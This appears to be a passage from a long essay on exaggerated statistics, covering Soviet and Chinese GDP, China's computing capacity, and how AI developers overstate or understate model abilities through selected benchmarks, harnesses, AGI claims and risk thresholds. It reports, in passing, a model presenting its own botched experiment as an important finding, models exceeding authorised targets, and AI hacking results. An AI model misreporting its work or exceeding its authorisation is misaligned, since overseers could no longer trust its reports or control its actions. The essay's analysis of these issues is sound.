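The choice of base year also raised reported growth, even without inflation. Imagine a country that makes 1 machine and 10 loaves of bread in 1928, and 10 machines and 12 loaves twenty years later. Meanwhile, mass production cuts the price of a machine from 10 loaves to 2. At the early prices, output rises from 20 to 112, or 5.6 times. At the late prices, it rises from 12 to 32, or 2.7 times. Both calculations are legitimate, but the Soviet government published the kind that gave the higher number. It also left small workshops out of the starting figure,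 so when factories replaced them, the factories' output counted as growth without the workshops' lost output being subtracted.

When a figure was bad enough, the Soviet government suppressed it. The 1937 census found 16 million fewer people than expected, partly because of famine, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Those Fishy-Looking Russian Economic Stats Look A Lot Like Those Fishy-Looking Soviet Economic Stats*. Stalin's government declared that the census had been sabotaged and executed the officials in charge.

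### Rebuilding the accounts

Western specialists came to assume that Soviet statisticians distorted and withheld figures more often than they invented them. The government ran the economy with the same numbers it published, so pure invention would have misled its own planners. A factory that reported steel it hadn't made would also face complaints from the factory waiting for it. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that small falsifications were widespread but large ones were dangerous. After 1991, the archives confirmed how hidden inflation had worked.

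The rule had exceptions. In March 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Cooking the Soviet Books* reported that several Western experts had begun to find outright deception in Soviet statistics. They estimated that national income grew 0.8% in both 1985 and 1986, while official figures were above 3%. Later figures based on CIA estimates only partly support their correction, showing that output per person was flat in 1985 but rose 3.1% in 1986.

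If Soviet figures were distorted rather than invented, an outsider could hope to correct them. The American economist Abram Bergson began this work in the 1940s, and the CIA later took it over. Bergson started from physical quantities, such as tons of coal and numbers of lorries, rather than the official totals. He needed prices to combine these quantities, but Soviet prices reflected taxes and subsidies more than costs. He therefore subtracted the taxes, added back the subsidies and allowed for the cost of capital and land, which Soviet prices largely ignored.

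Suppose a bottle of vodka sells for 10 roubles, of which 8 are tax, and a sack of coal sells for 5 roubles after a subsidy of 3. At official prices the vodka counts for twice as much as the coal, but at cost it counts for a quarter as much (2 roubles against 8). An economy that expands its distilleries and neglects its mines will therefore look much healthier at official prices than at cost.

Analysts correcting official figures could also get prices wrong. The Soviet government published a defence budget of about 17 billion roubles that hardly changed during the 1970s, and Western analysts ignored it. The CIA instead counted Soviet weapons and troops and estimated what each would cost in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate, which raised defence from 6–8% of Soviet national output to 11–13%. The CIA had learned that Soviet factories spent far more roubles on each weapon than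 it had assumed, so the same forces were a much heavier burden on the economy. Critics noted that the agency had doubled both the total and the share spent on equipment and construction, a fourfold increase for those items, and they doubted that prices alone could explain it.

### The law of equal cheating

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed a shortcut for anyone who couldn't rebuild the Soviet accounts. He saw no reason to think that Soviet managers would "falsify more in one year than in another". If they always padded their reports by the same proportion, reported output would be too high but the reported growth rate would be right. Economists called this the law of equal cheating.

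Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105:

| Padding | Reported in year 1 | Reported in year 2 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 105 | 5% |
| 10% in both years | 110 | 115.5 | 5% |
| Rises from 10% to 13% | 110 | 118.65 | 7.9% |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 110 | 110.25 | 0.2% |

In general, if true growth is g and padding goes from b₁ to b₂, reported growth is (1 + g)(1 + b₂)/(1 + b₁) − 1. A small change in padding can outweigh the real change in output. A government may find it hard to stop padding because, as in the last row, a growing economy appears to stall in the year its statisticians become more honest.

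Economists used the law for decades without testing it. In the party's files, Harrison found 88 proven cases of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962. They were spread very unevenly, with peaks during the war, in Stalin's last full year and in 1960. That year, provinces were trying to meet Khrushchev's promise to match American meat consumption, partly by selling the same meat to the state more than once.

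In these files, the average loss was larger in years with more cases, which is fairly good evidence that cheating rose and fell. If the peaks only reflected harder investigation, the average loss should have been smaller in those years, because investigators who try harder should pick up more small offences. But eighty-eight cases in twenty years are too few to show how much cheating changed the growth of the whole economy.

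In the best-known recalculation, published in a Moscow literary magazine in 1987, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin argued that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with about ninetyfold in the official statistics. Over 57 years, those figures imply annual growth of roughly 3.3% and 8.2%. If the official series had overstated output by a constant proportion, the two growth rates would have been the same. This doesn't refute Nove, whose claim was only about managers' false reports. Hidden inflation was a separate problem, and it accumulated with every new product.

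Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, sets Khanin's later figures beside the official and American ones, in average growth per year:

| Period | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 1960–65 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 1965–70 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 1970–75 | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 1975–80 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980–85 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
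| 1985–87 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Khanin's column is the fairer comparison with the official one because the CIA measured a broader total that includes services. Until 1985, the official growth rate exceeded Khanin's by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points in every period. Because growth was overstated so steadily, the overstatement of total output kept compounding. A reader in 1980 could still have learned from the official series that growth was much slower than it had been ten years earlier, even though the official rate of 4.2% was too high.

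After the Soviet Union broke up, the bias may have changed direction. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted that Russian firms now had a reason to underreport output to avoid tax, although some still exaggerated it to get loans or subsidies. If firms had overstated output by 10% under central planning and then hid 10% of it in the market economy, reported output would have fallen by 18% even if actual output had not changed. Nobody knows the real proportions. Output certainly collapsed in those years, but some of the measured collapse was probably due to the change in firms' reporting incentives.

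### Did the CIA overestimate the Soviet economy?

As the Soviet Union collapsed, critics accused the CIA of having exaggerated the size of the Soviet economy all along. They argued that the agency still relied too much on Soviet data and counted goods without asking whether anyone wanted them. A pair of shoes that fell apart in a month, or took three hours of queuing to buy, was worth less than an American pair.

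The critics had a strong case that the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. For 1989 the CIA put Soviet output per person at 57% of the American level when it valued both countries' output in dollars, and at 34% when it used roubles. Such gaps are normal because each country makes more of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger at the other's prices. The geometric mean of the two figures, a common compromise, is 44%. Other estimates for the 1980s ranged from 12% to 56%. The economic historian Angus Maddison's widely used dataset gives 31% for 1990. By that standard the CIA's dollar figure was much too high, though no formula settles how much to discount output for the poor quality of the goods.

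Compounded from 1950 to 1987, the official growth rates in the table imply that the Soviet economy grew about elevenfold, while Khanin's and the CIA's rates both imply that it grew about fourfold. Khanin, one of the harshest critics of Soviet statistics, thus reached almost the same total as the CIA. Defenders of the CIA add that its methods were open, so others could find and correct its errors, whereas some of the lowest estimates rested on intuition and anecdote.

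Harrison sides with the defenders and thinks the debate rewarded whoever produced the lowest number. Discounting a suspect figure further doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. One careful Western study of Soviet machinery, where new products were most common and hidden inflation should have been worst, found growth close to the official figures.

### Checking growth from space

Bergson's method took years of work on a single country. Satellites now allow a quicker check on many countries at once. Growing economies usually give off more light at night, and a statistics office can't alter the satellite images. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares this light with reported gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

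Martinez tests whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP under authoritarian governments. He doesn't use light to calculate a correct GDP figure for each country, because it is a poor measure of any one country's output. Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but about 4% more in autocracies. Something must explain the extra percentage point. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which has the same title as the paper, gives the example of a government reporting 2.7% growth when true growth is 2%.

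Autocracies might instead grow in ways that produce less light, for example by opening mines rather than shops. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), an earlier draft, tests for this and finds that differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity don't explain the gap. The more persuasive evidence is that the gap appears in investment and government spending, which are based on the government's own records, but not in private consumption or trade, which can be checked against household surveys and trading partners' records. It is also larger in years of weak growth and before elections. Among poor countries that at first qualified for cheap development loans, it appears only after they become too rich to qualify, when they no longer gain by looking poor.

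The gap is absent in countries that have signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing data. Outside standards may make governments report more honestly, or governments that already report honestly may just be more likely to sign up.

The 35% figure would imply that China's reported growth of 5% was really 3.7%. Because the figure is an average over many autocracies, this is a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows only China's form of government, but there is better evidence on China itself.

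### The dispute over China's accounts

China's provinces compile their own GDP figures, and Beijing promotes provincial officials partly on growth. From the mid-2000s, the provincial figures added up to about 5% more than the national total. The national statistics bureau knows that provinces inflate their figures and adjusts them down. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines whether those adjustments are large enough.

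Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts, which local officials have no reason to exaggerate because they must hand most of the money to Beijing. Until about 2008, the receipts broadly supported the bureau's corrections. After that, reported industrial output grew faster than the receipts did. From this, Chen and colleagues estimate that true growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate.

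The economist David Dollar, in a comment published with the paper, noted that China had changed its tax exemptions for exporters during the 2008 financial crisis, which alone could have slowed the receipts. A second method in the paper predicts output from other indicators, and a version using only electricity, rail freight and trade puts the overstatement at 0.6 points. Almost all of the disagreement between the two methods is about 2010 and 2011. For 2012 to 2016 they give 1.3 and 1.0 points, so Dollar concluded that about one point was robust.

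Other economists have found no sign of manipulation, or have argued that China understates its growth. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and two colleagues at the US Federal Reserve built an alternative growth series from indicators including industrial output, retail sales, property data and other countries' records of exports to China. In that series, growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official figures barely moved. From 2020 the two series match closely, at around 5% in the latest quarters, and the economists conclude that China has not recently been overstating its growth.

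That conclusion depends on an assumption they state openly. They take the long-run trend from the official figures and use the other indicators only for the ups and downs around it. If China had overstated its growth by two percentage points every year, the alternative series would also contain those two points, so the method can't detect a constant overstatement, though it is good at detecting smoothing.

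In *China's Economy* (2025), written for a consultancy's clients, Rosen, Wright and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate 2025 growth at 2.5 to 3.0%, against an official 5.2% for the first three quarters. About three-quarters of the difference comes from investment. Official project data showed investment from July to November 11% lower than a year earlier, yet in the GDP accounts investment was still adding to growth. The Bank of Finland's estimate lies in between, about one percentage point below the official 5.0% for the whole of 2025, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026).

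| Estimate | Period | Overstatement of yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tax receipts | 2010–16 | 1.8 points |
| Chen and colleagues, electricity, freight and trade | 2010–16 | 0.6 points |
| Barcelona and colleagues | 2020–24 | None found |
| Bank of Finland | 2025 | About 1 point |
| Rosen and colleagues | 2025 | 2.2 to 2.7 points |

The best-supported estimate of the overstatement in the 2010s is about one point, which is also plausible for 2025. The higher estimate for 2025 depends on how far investment really fell, and the project data that show a collapse have been exaggerated in the past. In December 2025 the Communist Party's newspaper quoted Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop inflating growth. If some of them had already begun to remove old padding from their investment reports, the measured fall would be steeper than the real one, as in the last row of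 the table on equal cheating. Rosen and colleagues say the fall is fast enough to raise doubts about the data. But they also point to weak lending and a deep slump in construction, so the removal of padding is unlikely to explain all of the fall.

### China's computing capacity

China also publishes its total computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. In October 2023, the industry ministry and five other bodies set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, 35% of it suited to AI.

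A total of this kind adds up what computers could do at full speed, so an idle data centre counts as much as a busy one. It also depends on the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's A100 chip, which Chinese companies bought in large numbers before the United States restricted its export, is rated at 19.5 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion with the 16-bit numbers common in AI. The AI part of the target, 105 exaflops, would take about 5.4 million A100s at the first rating and about 340,000 at the second. Totals for different years or countries are comparable only if they use the same precision.

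New chips could inflate the total for computing capacity much as new tractors inflated Soviet output figures. Chip makers also advertise speeds for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which are even higher. If each new chip were counted at its highest advertised speed while older chips kept their old ratings, measured capacity would grow faster than the country's ability to train models. If the definitions stayed fixed, Nove's shortcut of trusting the total's growth more than its size might work.

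A provincial official with a computing target has much the same incentive to exaggerate as one with a GDP target, and the ministry that announced a national target would like to meet it. Rhodium Group argues that a high GDP figure encourages companies to see China as a source of future growth and helps its diplomats present the country's rise as inevitable. A high computing figure could do the same for its AI industry. But owners of chips that reached China in breach of American export controls would rather not declare them, and a very large total could strengthen the case in Washington for stricter controls, which gives China a reason to report less. The net bias is probably upward, though this is less certain than for GDP.

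The best outside check would be to count chips by adding foreign makers' sales to China to estimates of Chinese factories' output. This resembles testing GDP against trading partners' records, but the count would be least reliable for smuggled chips and those made in China. Electricity use offers a second check. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 5.4 million of them running at full power would need about 2.2 gigawatts before cooling, while 340,000 would need about 0.13. Analysts could not miss a difference that large in the power supply of known data centres. But low consumption could mean either that the chips don't exist or that they are idle. To tell which, analysts would need records that cost someone money to inflate, as value-added tax records do, such as what data centres' customers paid for computing time.

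## How AI developers overstate what their models can do

An AI developer that exaggerates can impress several audiences at once, whereas a Chinese provincial official who pads the growth figures mainly wants to impress Beijing. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards selling shares to the public, according to Forlini's *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Claims of high capability could raise the price investors would pay and persuade customers to spend more. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra, launched that month, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, so each task cost about 75% more at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Researchers with several job offers may prefer the laboratory that seems to have the strongest models, especially if it pays them partly in shares. Governments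 choosing a supplier may have little evidence beyond published scores, and Stanford HAI warns that decisions about funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmarks.

### Publishing the best of many results

Most exaggeration starts from a true result. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish them all. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Cohere, a smaller developer, tested four in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but they based their counts on a sample of the site's own contests.

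Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and each one's measured score differs from its true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, and the highest of four about 10 points too high. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

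Meta also entered a different model from the one it released. The entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, ranked second. When the site later tested the public version, it ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the company fudged its Llama 4 results.

A developer can get a similar advantage by repeating its own tests. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. OpenAI cut Astra's listed hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later restored it to 4.2%. It also lowered the mathematics test score it listed for Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that such changes were routine and that most results vary by a few percentage points from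 run to run.

Some of the changes went against OpenAI's interest. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test rose, and a higher score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test made Astra's improvement look smaller. TNW judges that the changes still mostly favoured Astra, but five changes are too few to show intent. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, made the more serious complaint that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a 4.2% rate by about 0.6 points, so a fall to 2% would need another explanation. With 100 questions, chance would typically move it by 2 points, so it could explain the fall.

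Developers can also make a model look more capable by choosing which graphs to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the charts in OpenAI's November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra as "somewhat selected". Most plotted scores against cost. OpenAI's models reached a given score much more cheaply than Anthropic's, but the two companies' best scores were similar. Such charts help customers on a budget but are weak evidence of which company has the more capable model.

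Developers also choose who sees a model first. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. Early access doesn't always produce praise. Two early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra, Theo Browne and Matt Shumer, attacked it on the day of its release, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Browne called the release OpenAI's worst model launch ever, although he also praised the model's code and its skill at using a computer.

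### One model with two scores

The same release produced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that is easy to misread. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. A model needs a *harness* to play them, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses two. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses a developer's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows long.

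| Model | Games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products do neither, so the company considered the low score a poor guide to how the model would perform for its customers.

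This argument is good when applied to customers, for whom the standard score would understate what the model can do, but weaker when applied to intelligence. ARC Prize designed the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and thinks a truly general AI should succeed with it. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points more than its score in the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting, so the software around this model mattered more than how long it reasoned.

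The lower score became public because ARC Prize had decided in September to publish and label both results for future models. But a headline usually has room for only one number. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) put the 100% in its title, and the opening summary of OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had also given only 99.9%.

Readers then compare the number with older scores from the standard harness. In September many outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW later admitted that it had done so too. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still about an eightfold improvement, but the mismatched figures made it look nearly thirteenfold.

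Comparisons with people also need care. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of moves among members of the public who finished the level, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work.

### High scores and usable work

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards". That month the research group Epoch AI published a test of this kind of claim, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's work and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to employees. None of the models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark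 results.

Epoch had found much the same in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

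A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, since one serious mistake can spoil the rest. Another test simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met more of the test's criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. To illustrate, if a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). A developer could truthfully advertise the 84% even though customers who need finished work would care more about the 3%.

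Epoch's test is itself biased towards low scores. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test useful for measuring progress, but the score then understates the share of Epoch's work that models can do. A small research group's work is also not typical of every profession. The results are good evidence that index scores are a poor guide to whether work is ready to use, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's claim about "industry standards", in which OpenAI names neither an industry nor a standard.

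### Discoveries and who made them

Developers can exaggerate their model's part in a scientific discovery, even though a discovery is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's October report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

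Anthropic had told the New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. Both statements could be true even if Mestre is right about the guidance, because a scientist can guide a search without seeing anyone's transcript. Two groups could also have found the same system independently. Neither side disputes that the enzyme system exists, although its function was still unknown in early October. They disagree about whether the finding was new and how far Claude led the work. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle the second question.

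OpenAI faced a similar complaint the same month, after its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Forlini reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem with OpenAI's Codex accused the company of searching their logs and using their work. OpenAI denied this, but conceded that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Mathematicians can check whether the proof is correct, but they can't tell from the proof alone how much of the reasoning was the model's own.

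### A contract that depended on AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-6 Astra as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such a claim would once have had consequences for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, because from 2019 its rights covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached.

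OpenAI could gain by setting the bar for AGI low, since declaring that it had reached AGI would let it keep later models from Microsoft, and Microsoft could gain by setting it high. Their chief executives' public remarks fit these financial incentives, though both men may have meant what they said. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The next month Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Information had reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which required AGI to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profit.

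In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI. Under an April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, subject to a cap, and Microsoft's rights to the models still last until 2032 but are no longer exclusive.

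The amendment largely removed OpenAI's contractual reason to declare AGI early, but it also removed a check on weak declarations. Under the 2025 terms, a declaration meant to end the payments would have gone to the experts, and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would have had reason to contest a weak one. Brockman could make his claim in September 2026 without triggering an expert review or a challenge from Microsoft. ARC Prize, whose test supplied some of the best evidence for the claim, declined to endorse it. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

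### What the law punishes

American law is strictest about claims that someone can check. Courts generally tolerate *puffery*, which is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on it. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably puffery, because people can't agree on how to measure either quality. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that in a test of whether models exceed their instructions, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a factual claim, so OpenAI would need evidence for it.

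The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them in advertising. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing.

Some slogans also contain a factual claim. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC objected that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in an order finalised in 2025. OpenAI also compares its product with professionals when it promises work that matches industry standards, but it does publish test results for such work.

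False claims to investors can lead to criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued over the same claims. In January 2025 it had settled with Presto Automation, which had implied that its system for taking drive-through restaurant orders removed the need for human order-takers. Most orders still needed human help.

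In these cases the product fell far short of a specific promise. It is harder to hold a developer liable for a true result that it has chosen carefully. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that staying silent does not by itself break the main rule against misleading investors, but that a half-truth can. A developer that publishes its five best results out of twenty is therefore fairly safe if it makes no broader claim, but takes a greater risk if it calls those five typical.

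### Whether danger warnings are advertising

Some critics think that developers also advertise by warning about their own models. They argue that a model too dangerous to release must be powerful, and that investors and customers want powerful models. A developer loses little by giving such a warning if it can still sell to chosen partners, and outsiders can't test the claim without access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and offered it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing".

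Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which soon did something similar. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking and restricted the model's strongest abilities to selected partners. The launch announcement then listed a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, among the model's achievements. OpenAI thus presented the same ability to regulators as a danger and to buyers as a strength, which is good evidence that warnings can work as advertising.

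Defenders of the developers reply that no sensible company would advertise in a way that invites regulation, and that holding back a product loses sales. The reply has some merit, but David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in October 2025 that Anthropic wanted regulation and was using fear to get it. Strict rules can favour a large company if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. There is also evidence that the fear is sincere. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon was accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of moving too fast, so he had little reason to promote either. Even if the belief is sincere, it could be wrong, and a company could still profit from it.

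Tests by outsiders are better evidence of whether a developer's warnings are justified than its motives are. If warnings were only advertising, independent testers should find nothing unusual about the models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the model for disinformation and other abuse. That August two recent graduates published a replica. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated its text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). So GPT-2 could write convincingly, but the warning about harm was at best premature.

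The warning about Mythos Preview is better supported. Britain's AISI found that the model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI would not conclude that the model could break into well-protected systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find.

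Other results were less impressive. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project curl, received a list of five "confirmed" flaws Mythos Preview had found in its code. His team agreed that only one was a real security flaw, and a minor one, and he concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. But curl's developers had already searched its code with other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. The security company AISLE showed that small open-weight models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but it gave them the relevant pieces of code, so they did not have to do the hard work of searching an entire program.

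These tests show that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, as Anthropic said, but less far ahead of other tools than some of the publicity implied. They can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give some later evidence about the danger in *The Epoch Brief*, reporting that by November an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws, but anyone with the hardware could download the model and try the same.

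## Why AI developers understate what their models can do

Calling a model dangerous may attract customers, but it can also lead the government to restrict the model. On 12 June 2026, two months after Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's hacking skills, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. A June executive order had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

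The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can lose sales by looking capable. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have avoided the withdrawal by claiming less, because American officials can test models for themselves. But after Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks, other developers who saw this had a new reason to describe their next models modestly.

### What a developer gains by staying under a threshold

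The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Computing power is easier to check than ability, but the Act lets a developer argue that its model doesn't pose these risks despite exceeding the threshold. A developer that succeeds avoids these duties, so it has an incentive to describe its model as unremarkable.

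California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for identifying potentially catastrophic abilities, but they set those thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

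Suppose placing a model above a capability threshold would delay its release and cost its developer $10 million in sales. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not deter the developer from understating the model's ability, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. A fine of that size would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were above 1 in 30.

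A developer can move a threshold instead of understating what its model can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects leading developers to do this, or get around the rule another way, when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a clearly risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. Anthropic has reworded its thresholds, and the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. Narrowing a threshold can have the same effect as understating a test result, but outsiders can compare the old wording with the new.

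Developers also have a competitive reason to understate what their models can do. If a company reports that AI has doubled its pace of research, it encourages its rivals to automate their own. Anthropic keeps one of its strongest models, which it calls Model 2, for its own staff. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is too specialised to sell, that it is too dangerous, or that releasing it would speed up other developers.

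### Two disputes at OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated its hacking ability as "high" under its own safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating also required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its published policy, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without them.

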